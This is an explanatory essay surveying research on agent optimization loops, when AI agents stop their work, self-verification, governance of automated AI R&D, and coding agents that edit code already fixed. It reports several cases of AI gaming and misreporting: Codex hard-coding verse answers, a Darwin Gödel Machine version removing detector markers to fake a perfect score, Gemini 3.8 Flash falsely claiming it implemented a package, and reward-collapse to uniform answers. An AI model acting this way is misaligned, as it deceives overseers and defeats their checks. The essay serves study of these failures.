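Other experiments found a substantial gap between validation and test results. MLE-bench measures how well agents do in past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Competitors can't see the test scores, but the increase shows that agents had often found a better version than the one they submitted.

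In that earlier work, agents split the data and calculated their validation scores themselves. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this with a stricter procedure, in which they set aside 10% of the labeled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final version. They kept the same split for every candidate, hid both sets of labels, and used a separate program to calculate the scores. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agents' submissions beat.

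| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program, with fixed and hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agents made no progress after the first day when they used their own scoring, but they kept improving under the stricter procedure. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours to the stricter procedure, slightly less than the differences in the table. The submitted version still scored about four points lower on the test than the best version.

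The researchers blame the earlier stagnation on noisy evaluation, not on memorized validation data. When each candidate is scored on a different split, a weaker candidate can win because its split is easier. Bugs can also stall the search. In one case, faulty evaluation code gave a candidate a perfect score, which no later candidate could beat. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, choosing the final version on data reserved for that choice should have helped considerably, but it made little difference.

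I find this explanation convincing for these runs, but the stricter procedure changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, so most of it can't have built up over a long search, and stopping early would not have removed that part.

Even with reliable scoring, long searches bring diminishing returns. A version of the system with a stronger language model reached 71.7% after three hours and 81.5% after 24 hours, then gained 1.6 points over the next two days. On eight GPUs, those two days amount to 384 GPU-hours per competition.

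### Small validation sets

Fixed, hidden validation data can still mislead a search if there is too little of it. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, let agents improve models that predict properties such as how long a drug stays in the body. The agents never saw the test labels. On a group of 22 tasks, changes to the model code improved validation results by an average of 4.1% over about 100 trials, but test results by only 0.3%. The gap was already present in the first version the loop kept, so stopping after fewer trials would probably not have closed it.

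The loop made real progress on four other tasks, where changes to the model code improved validation results by 6.6% and test results by 4.2%. But when agents added outside training data for the same tasks, validation results rose by 2.2% while test results fell by 1.9%. The outside data apparently came from measurements unlike those in the test set. For open-ended searches, Ning and colleagues recommend testing the chosen version once after the search ends, rather than limiting what the search can learn from validation data, as the ladder does. This test can detect both lucky validation results and unsuitable data, but it comes too late to guide the search.

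### When agents can see the answers

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used a Karpathy-style loop to build software for an app that checks memorized recitations of the Quran. The software had to use an imperfect transcript to identify the verses a person had recited. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each did three runs in each of two studies. The instructions were to stop a run after 30 experiments or one hour, or after about 15 experiments without improvement.

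In the first study, the agents optimized their score on all 258 recordings, and failure reports showed the correct verses. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average error score of 0.078, where an empty program scores 2.0. It had rejected no more than four experiments in any run, so it stopped long before the instructions required. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, though it was only modestly ahead of Claude after 13. It reached 0.007 largely by writing answers for particular recordings into its program, which contained 19 to 41 verse numbers in each run, while Claude's programs contained none.

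For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings as a test set and told both agents that it existed. They also removed the correct verses from the failure reports, and they isolated the runs from each other after one Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution. No program in this study contained memorized verse numbers. Telling the agents about the test set may have helped, but removing the correct verses also made memorizing them much harder, and the researchers did not test the changes separately.

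Codex still optimized hard in the second study. In two of its three runs, its error fell to about 0.008 on the training recordings but was about ten times higher on the test. The extra optimization did no visible harm, and Codex averaged an error of 0.085 on the main part of the test score, compared with 0.121 for Claude, which again ran fewer experiments on average. The comparison is uncertain with three runs each, but here the agent that optimized harder produced the better general method once it could no longer copy answers.

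### Why the results differ

The experiments differ mainly in what the agents could see and in how noisy the score was.

| Experiment | What the agents could see | Validation data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, main experiments | Total score or one bit | Fixed, 5,000 to 50,000 examples on most tasks | Validation and holdout results stayed close |
| Bertran and colleagues, provoked overfitting | Examples and labels | Fixed, often much smaller | Large gap at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
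| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, agents' own scoring | Labels and their own scores | Splits varied | No progress after a day |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, separate scoring | Total score | Fixed, 10% of the labels | Continued progress |
| Ning and colleagues, molecules | Scores for each task | Fixed, small | Some gains vanished on test data |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, first study | Correct answers after failures | The same 258 recordings throughout | Codex memorized answers |
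| Askarbekuly and colleagues, second study | No test data | 151 recordings, separate test set | No memorized verse numbers |

In the worst failures, agents trained on validation data or copied answers, and they did so only when they could read them. An agent that sees only a total score could in principle extract the labels with something like the majority-vote attack, but none of these agents is known to have tried. Trying ordinary research ideas, such as a different optimizer or a larger batch, reveals little about individual examples.

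Noise causes the gaps that arise without cheating. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by 0.3 points on 5,000 examples and by 1.7 points on 200. On the smaller set, the best of 100 equally good candidates will probably look several points better than it is. One-bit feedback doesn't prevent this, because noise can make the bit wrong.

The effect of instructions is harder to isolate. Claude and Codex received the same instructions in the first recitation study but behaved differently, so instructions don't fully determine whether an agent exploits a score. Bertran and colleagues changed both the instructions and what the agents could see, as did Askarbekuly and colleagues. Until someone varies the instructions alone, restricting access is the safer measure, since it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

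Stopping earlier would have helped in only some of these cases. In the first recitation study, ending Codex's runs at experiment 13 would have prevented much of the memorization, because most of it came later. In the molecular study and on MLE-bench, the gap appeared near the start, so the remedy was to measure better. With a large hidden validation set, the main reason to stop was the cost of further experiments.

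## A model that declares its own optimization finished

In the recitation study, Claude ended its own runs well before its instructions required it to. Most of the other loops leave that decision to a program that counts rounds or checks scores. Letting Claude or another model decide has some appeal because the model can read the whole record of the run and may have a fair idea of what is left to try. But a misunderstanding that spoils the model's work can also spoil its judgment of that work.

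### Quitting a search for faster code

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) used a language model to speed up loop nests, the blocks of repeated calculation that take up most of the running time in much scientific software. The model chooses combinations of transformations from a short list, such as splitting a loop across processor cores or working through a large table in small blocks, but doesn't write the new code itself. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, checks that the transformed code would still compute the same result, runs it, and reports the speedup. The model uses that report to choose its next combination.

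When the model finds nothing promising left to try, it issues the command no_further_transformations. Its instructions set no limit on attempts and warn that the compiler might request more of them.

Merouani and colleagues ran the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 40 times on each of 150 test programs. It often quit too soon, typically right after a large speedup or after several failures in a row. The researchers attribute quitting after a speedup to conservatism, since another change might have undone the gain. About two thirds of all the model's proposals failed before they ran, either because they broke the rules for writing commands or because they would have changed the program's result. A string of failures was therefore common and only weak evidence that no faster version existed.

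To measure the loss, Merouani and colleagues compared runs that ended when the model first tried to quit with runs in which the software refused the first request, the first two, and so on. Refusing helped, but only runs that continued past the fifth request did about as well as runs that always made 30 optimization attempts. Further refusals gained little. In 2% of cases, the model kept trying to quit until the conversation reached its length limit, which wasted tokens.

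Whether the model quits too soon also depends on how valuable a faster program is. The typical speedup was 1.41 times after one attempt, 2.15 after 10, 2.68 after 30 and 3.06 after 75. Thirty attempts took about nine minutes on average. One of the test programs originally ran for three seconds. At the typical speedups, going from 10 attempts to 30 would take about six more minutes and save 0.28 seconds per run, so the time saved would exceed the extra search time after roughly 1,300 runs. Nobody told the model how often the program would run, so it had no basis for this comparison.

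Restarting helped more than continuing. The best of five runs of 30 attempts typically reached a speedup of 3.54, though together they used twice as many attempts as the single run of 75. On several programs, the 40 runs ended in distinct clusters of speedups, which suggests that a run tends to settle on one approach and refine it. A model in a slow cluster could be right that no small change would help and still be far from the best version. A restart removes the history that led the model there. Restarting also uses fewer tokens per attempt, because the software resends the whole conversation every time.

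Even when a model is right that nothing is left to try, that is true only for the tools it has. On a program for Cholesky factorization, a standard matrix calculation, fewer than 5% of the model's proposals ran, and the model achieved almost no speedup. Pluto, a conventional optimizer with a larger set of transformations, did better on the same program.

The experiment on quitting tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. Newer models may quit at different points, but they face the same difficulty, because the results so far don't show what an untried approach would achieve.

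### When checking is easier than solving

A model's judgment of its own work is useful if the model recognizes a good answer more reliably than it produces one. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, checking a finished Sudoku grid is easier than searching for the solution, because it only requires looking at each row, column and box.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. A model writes many answers to each question, scores them itself, and keeps those it scores highest. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 60% of all answers are right and 66% of the kept ones are, the gap is 6 percentage points. A strong model has fewer errors left to remove, so the paper also divides the gap by the share of all answers that are wrong, which here gives 6/40, or 15%.

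With some scoring methods, this relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Factual questions showed essentially no gap, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained much from checking their own answers, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a given model to check.

Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers they had kept and repeated the process. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. At that point the model's own scores can no longer be used to separate its good answers from its bad ones, so further rounds can't improve it. But calculating the gap requires the correct answers, so the model can't detect this stopping point on its own.

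### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. The models often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

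Huang and colleagues showed that some of the gains earlier papers had reported from self-correction depended on using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct answers were used this way and fell slightly when they weren't. The model could fix some of its errors but couldn't identify which answers needed fixing.

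Training has since changed this. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) started with a version of Gemini 1.5 that got 52.6% of competition mathematics problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. After training that rewarded successful corrections, it scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, go further. DeepSeek's R1 learned to re-examine its own steps through rewards for correct final answers, and current models routinely catch mistakes this way.

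The 2023 result therefore no longer describes what models can do. But these models learned to check their work from rewards based on external checks, such as known answers and software tests. Their self-checks are probably most reliable on similar tasks and less reliable on tasks where nobody could mark the answers.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and a judge approves 90% of the correct answers. If the judge also approves 30% of the wrong ones, it approves 63 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so an approved answer is right 87.5% of the time. Now suppose the judge is the same model and shares most of the misunderstandings behind the wrong answers, so it approves 80% of them. It approves 63 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and an approved answer is right about 72% of the time. The judge's approval raises the chance that an answer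 is right by only about two percentage points, and asking it again would add even less.

Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Shared errors do more damage when the model also trains on the judge's verdicts. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem many times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every answer that matched it. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did in training with the real answers. With longer training it collapsed, because the model learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. Its answers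 then always agreed, which earned almost the maximum reward.

If the model had used its own consistency to decide when to stop, its measured confidence would have been highest just after this collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to end training in time. Taking the majority answers from an earlier, fixed version of the model also helped, because the model could no longer change the labels by changing its own answers.

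### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes the opposite ideal. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program works on its task while another searches systematically for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function defining the rewards to maximize.

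The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching),

where u is the expected total reward from that moment on. The right side includes any better rewrites that the search may find later, so a rewrite that merely improves on the current program may not qualify.

Suppose the machine earns one unit of reward an hour and has 100 hours left. A possible rewrite would raise its hourly reward to 1.2 units but delete the part that searches for proofs. Rewriting now would yield 120 units. If ten more hours of searching would lead to a version that earns 1.5 units an hour, searching first would yield 10 + 90 × 1.5 = 145 units, so the machine should keep searching. With only 15 hours left, rewriting now would yield 18 units and searching first 17.5, so rewriting now is better.

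Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written down formally, every rewrite made in this way is globally optimal, meaning it has a higher expected utility than waiting for the search to find an alternative. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Any such system of axioms also leaves some true statements unprovable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so the machine would miss improvements whose benefit is real but unprovable. The value of a proof also depends on the axioms and the utility function, so if the utility function is a proxy, the machine will prove only that a change raises the proxy.

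A Gödel machine also never stops searching just because it has found no rewrite it can prove useful. Shutting down the search would itself be a rewrite that needs a proof.

Nobody can prove in advance that a new prompt or training recipe will make a language model more useful, because the effect depends on billions of weights and on what users will ask. Practical systems therefore test each change. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code, tries each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. It raised its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, its developers asked it to stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version removed the markers that the developers' detector relied on and got a perfect score without fixing the problem.

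A system can combine proof and testing, as the search for faster loops did by using the compiler's check as the proof and a timed run as the test. Merouani and colleagues also tried a version without the proof, in which the model wrote the code itself and the software only compared the new code's output with the original's on one standard input. Of the faster programs that passed, 17.6% gave wrong results on random inputs, so a model that relied on that test to declare its work finished would have been wrong roughly one time in six.

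### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

Many agent systems have one model write a draft, another criticize it, and the first revise it, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested rules that use the content of the drafts to decide when to stop. Software converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two successive drafts is

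d = 1 − cos(angle between their embeddings),

which is zero if the embeddings point in the same direction. The rule stops the loop when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The draft grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds, although the correct answer was just "no". The distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft.

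A fuller version of the rule adds a quality score from a language model acting as a judge. It is meant to stop the loop only when the drafts have stopped both changing and improving, but the published code stops when either condition is met. The table shows results for 60 questions that each require combining facts from several texts. The baseline is a loop that always runs six rounds and has an average quality score of 0.670.

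| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when drafts stop changing or improving | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

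Comparing embeddings saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed limit of three rounds saved more, and returning the first draft saved the most and scored highest of any practical rule. Revision helped little on these questions, so there was little to gain from a better rule for stopping it. Shrivastava points out that the answers are short and longer writing tasks might benefit more from revision. The version with the judge stopped sooner but used over twice as many tokens as the full six rounds, because the judge read every draft.

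The critic never ended a loop early, whereas Gemini often tried to quit its search too soon. These were different models on different tasks, but the contrast suggests that how readily a model declares its work finished depends partly on the role its prompt gives it, since a model told to find faults will usually find some.

Shrivastava concludes from the last row that a much better draft often exists and that finding it is the main open problem. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same scores were used to select the best draft and to measure its quality. If six equally good drafts got scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best of the six would score about 0.11 above average. A second, independent judge could show how much of the gap is real. A single 8-billion-parameter model wrote, criticized and judged the drafts, so shared errors may have affected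 all the scores.

A small distance between drafts shows only that the writer has settled on an answer, which may be a mistake it keeps repeating. The rule is therefore better suited to saving tokens than to confirming that an answer is right. The betting test for prompt edits gives stronger evidence of improvement, but it needs tasks with known answers.

A developer can still use a model's statement that it is finished by treating it as a request to stop. The software could answer the first few requests by asking for a different approach, then start a fresh run, and end the search after several runs have failed to beat the best version so far on an outside test. This lets the model's knowledge of the run influence the decision without settling it. A fixed cap handles the rare model that does nothing but ask to stop.

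### When AI systems develop their successors

AI companies now use such loops to develop their next models. *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The primer uses "recursive self-improvement" for a version of this process that needs no human intervention.

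The share of work that people supervise closely is falling. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The AI governance research organization GovAI cites these figures in its paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

The AI Security Institute notes that as AI systems do more of the work of AI development, each generation has more influence on the next. If a model designs its successor's training and also judges the results, a flaw in its judgment can pass to the successor, which then judges the next model. Developers can limit this by having humans judge the results even after AI systems take over the experiments, and by using tests that the models under development did not help write.

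The institute also warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safety measures. Developers may therefore need to pause while performance on the true objective is still improving, because nobody can yet check whether the new system is safe. This reason to stop doesn't arise when tuning a single prompt.

GovAI recommends that governments place auditors inside the leading companies and require the companies to report how much of their research is automated and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. It also proposes monitoring high-stakes experiments, with the option to shut them down, and limiting how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would need a measure of capability, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure too, since a company close to the limit would benefit from a low score. Shutting down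 an experiment doesn't depend on such a measure, but someone has to notice the problem in time.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones.

It is less clear who would have the authority to stop a developer. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is meant to help develop standards but not to impose requirements. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation, along with controls on training and on companies' internal use of the AI systems they build.

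Some of the pressure for outside limits comes from the AI industry. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI development, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). A company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors, so it has a reason to carry on even if it correctly judges that it should stop.

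## Coding agents given a bug that is already fixed

An agent that decides when its work is finished should also recognize when there is nothing to do. Software maintenance provides a clear test of this, because bug reports often stay open after the bugs are fixed. Another developer may already have fixed the bug, or several users may have reported it separately. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) cites an estimate that duplicates can account for up to 49% of bug reports. An agent that receives a report of a fixed bug should check the code, say that the bug is gone and change nothing. Researchers call the decision to change nothing abstention.

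### FixedBench

Gloaguen and colleagues built the FixedBench benchmark from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each task, they applied the correct fix and then gave the agent the original report. An agent succeeds if it changes no executable code, though it may add tests, comments or documentation.

The study tested Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B in four harnesses, which are programs that let a model read files, run commands and edit code. The agents made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run each project's tests and the latest entry in its version history was the fix itself.

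The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly abstained.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

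Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug made it abstain less often, possibly because the instruction still ended with an order to fix something. Both models abstained most often when the instructions presented abstention as a valid outcome. None of the instructions significantly changed how many unfixed bugs the models could fix.

More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini, which abstained in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, not a significant difference. In the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, it abstained in 60.5% of cases. The two runs at the highest setting therefore differed by 5.3 percentage points, more than the 4.3-point difference between the lowest and highest settings.

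Easier access to evidence helped somewhat. With the bug report alone, GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell to 52.5% when the researchers removed the version history and left the agent to install the software it needed. It rose to 70.0% when the project already contained a test for the fixed bug.

Abstention rates also depend on the tasks. ETH SRI, the Zurich lab behind the benchmark, describes an earlier run that included newer and less well-known projects. In that run, GPT-5.4 mini abstained in only 24% of cases when given the report alone, and in 77% when given the option to abstain.

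The models tested on FixedBench are now dated. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5, the top model in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking, could fix 97% of the original bugs, compared with 61% to 73% for the two models in the table. Newer models may also abstain more reliably, but ETH SRI found that abstention did not track coding ability among the models it tested.

### Editing after finding the bug gone

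Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet did in each run, after checking its labels against their own on 50 runs. When Sonnet correctly abstained, it had looked at the version history in 64% of runs and reproduced the bug report's steps before editing in 49%. When it made unneeded edits, the figures were 31% and 30%. In 87% of the runs with unneeded edits, Sonnet fixed something other than the reported problem, and in 47% it made a change that did not affect the code's behavior.

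Some agents edited the code even after finding that the bug was already fixed. In one of ETH SRI's examples, the model GLM-5 found the earlier fix, hallucinated a bug in an unrelated part of the code, and changed the code there without checking whether the change had any effect.

The labels suggest that Sonnet's unneeded edits had two separate causes. With the bug report alone, Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was gone in only about a quarter of the runs with unneeded edits, so most of those edits came from not noticing. Telling it to reproduce the bug raised the share of all runs in which it noticed from 68% to 79.5%, but it still abstained in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it knew the bug was gone and edited anyway. With the option to abstain, it noticed about as often (81%) and abstained in 80.5% of runs, so it needed both a reason to check for the bug and permission to leave the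 code unchanged.

### Partly fixed code

The instruction that worked best on fixed code made agents too passive when the fix was wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks and applied a failed fix written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the agent still needed to edit the code.

GPT-5.4 mini wrongly abstained in 77.3% of cases with the bug report alone and in 93.6% with the option to abstain. Sonnet's rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The number of successful repairs changed less, because most edits failed anyway. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 5.3% of these bugs with the report alone and 2.9% with the option to abstain, compared with 24.4% when it started from the original code.

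Given only the report, GPT-5.4 mini left broken code unchanged more often than correct code (77.3% against 60.5%). The comparison is rough because the broken set excludes bugs that the weaker model could fix, but these figures don't suggest that the agent could tell a complete fix from an incomplete one.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five newer agents 198 flawed solutions that other agents had submitted as complete, along with only the original request. Most came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, where the typical flawed solution already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. All five agents did worse than when they started from scratch. On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell from 65.6% to 33.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 68.9% to 15.4%.

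In 59% to 88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agents could pass most of those tests when they started from scratch. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the visible tests and submitted the code unchanged. It then reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of the 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, while three of the other agents each did so in at most two of 30.

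A general preference for acting can't explain both these results and FixedBench's. Agents may instead believe what their starting point implies, such as that a bug exists when they are given a bug report, or that the work is done when they are given a solution that looks finished.

### One threshold, two errors

Suppose an agent estimates the probability p that a bug is still present. Let M be the cost of missing a real bug and U the cost of an unneeded edit. Editing is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)U, which means

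p > U / (U + M).

If missing a bug is four times as bad as making an unneeded edit, the agent should edit whenever it estimates more than a 20% chance that the bug is still present. Telling the agent that it may leave the code unchanged raises this threshold. This prevents some unneeded edits but also causes the agent to miss some bugs, because its estimates are no more accurate than before.

Giving GPT-5.4 mini the option to abstain prevented 28 unneeded edits per 100 fully fixed bugs but caused 16 wrongful abstentions per 100 partly fixed ones. If the two errors are equally bad, the option is worth giving unless partly fixed bugs are more than about 1.7 times as common as fully fixed ones.

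Agents with the same overall accuracy can have very different thresholds. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to decide whether a software change or a user's report called for new documentation. In its main test, 82 cases did and 35 didn't.

| Agent | Needed updates missed | Unneeded edits | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 82 | 18 of 35 | 95 of 117 |
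| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 of 82 | 5 of 35 | 95 of 117 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13 of 82 | 6 of 35 | 98 of 117 |
| Always edit (hypothetical) | 0 of 82 | 35 of 35 | 82 of 117 |

Scoring tasks in pairs helps distinguish an agent with good judgment from one whose threshold for acting happens to suit the test. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses 263 pairs, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should not, and gives credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts therefore scores zero. None of the 17 models tested reached 60%.

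Reducing both errors requires better evidence about the code. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blocks an edit until the agent has gathered specified evidence, such as reading the functions that depend on the code it is about to change. The program checks the log of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account of them. It raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points and slightly reduced token use. Those tasks all contained real bugs, so the program's effect on abstention is unknown.

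Li and colleagues found that agents often do better without the flawed solution in front of them, so a developer could also have one agent write tests from the bug report alone, before it sees any attempted fix, and then run those tests on the current code. A failed test would be a reason to edit the code, which could otherwise be left unchanged. This would still depend on how well the tests cover the report.

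### Unneeded edits in useful patches

Agents can also change too much while fixing a real bug. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful patches (sets of changes) by 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in human developers' patches. On DeepSWE, the figures were 20% and 21%. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent changed more than twice as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

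The comparison with developers is fragile, because tests miss some behavior that people want. When Goel and colleagues added a check on how the code behaved, agents did worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified. They also found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they examined changed what the program did, so reviewers can't safely ignore these blocks.

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified while writing the fix, and only 4% was left over from debugging. This is why stopping agents as soon as their own tests passed made almost no difference. Goel and colleagues then tried two ways to clean up finished patches.

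| Method | Share of unneeded blocks removed | Share of removals that were correct | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent justifies each change and drops the rest | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| Remove whatever the agent's and project's tests don't need | 67% | 46% | 89% |

The second method removes more unneeded code but also more needed code, much as an agent with a lower threshold for editing catches more bugs but makes more unneeded edits. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

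For small bugs, a simple instruction can reduce both kinds of error. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small faults into each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest correct repair. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines when changing one would have been enough. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the share of code changed beyond the smallest repair from 0.195 to 0.131 on average, and successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

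### Mistaken complaints

A user who wrongly objects to finished work can also prompt unneeded edits. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tests a remedy on five Gemini models. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately lists its main claims about the work, with the supporting checks and its confidence for each. If the user objects to a claim the agent was fairly sure of, it asks which case failed or tests the specific complaint before changing anything. The agent more readily revises claims it had doubted.

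In coding sessions with four of the models, the agents made unneeded edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. Recording claims first reduced this to between 23% and 50%.

The record helped more when agents wrote it before reading the criticism. Bui tested this with reports and calculations, some correct and some flawed. Without a record, agents spoiled 55% of the correct ones after mistaken criticism. This fell to 12% when they wrote the record before reading the criticism, but only to 45% when they wrote it afterwards. Agents that wrote the record first still corrected 23 of the 25 flawed ones, compared with 24 without a record.

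Telling agents to be stubborn only made them less willing to accept hints, so they rejected more valid ones as well as more mistaken ones. The earlier record gave them evidence to distinguish valid hints from mistaken ones. Averaged across both kinds of hint, agents given the record did at least as well as those given the best stubbornness instruction on every model Bui compared.

These results come from one company's models and from simulated users, whose mistaken complaints were usually brief and vague. A real user may be right about one point and wrong about another in the same message. Recording claims too early can also lead smaller models to leave unfinished code unchanged, so one version of the method writes the record only when the agent is unsure of its work.

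### The training explanation

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that agents edit too readily because nearly all the coding tasks in their reinforcement learning require a change. Suppose instead that 30% of the tasks are already fixed, that the model can fix 70% of real bugs, and that it earns one point for a correct fix or a correct abstention. Always editing earns an average of 0.49 points per task, while checking first and abstaining when the bug is already fixed earns up to 0.79. If every task contains a real bug, abstaining never earns a point and both strategies earn 0.70, so the model has no incentive to learn to check.

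Adding tasks whose bug is already fixed would not be enough if the reward depended only on passing tests, because an unnecessary but harmless edit would pass too. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair code, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with an added penalty for excess edits. With the penalty, excess editing fell from 0.189 to 0.050 and successful repairs rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. But every program needed a repair, so the result doesn't show that this training can teach a model to leave correct code alone.

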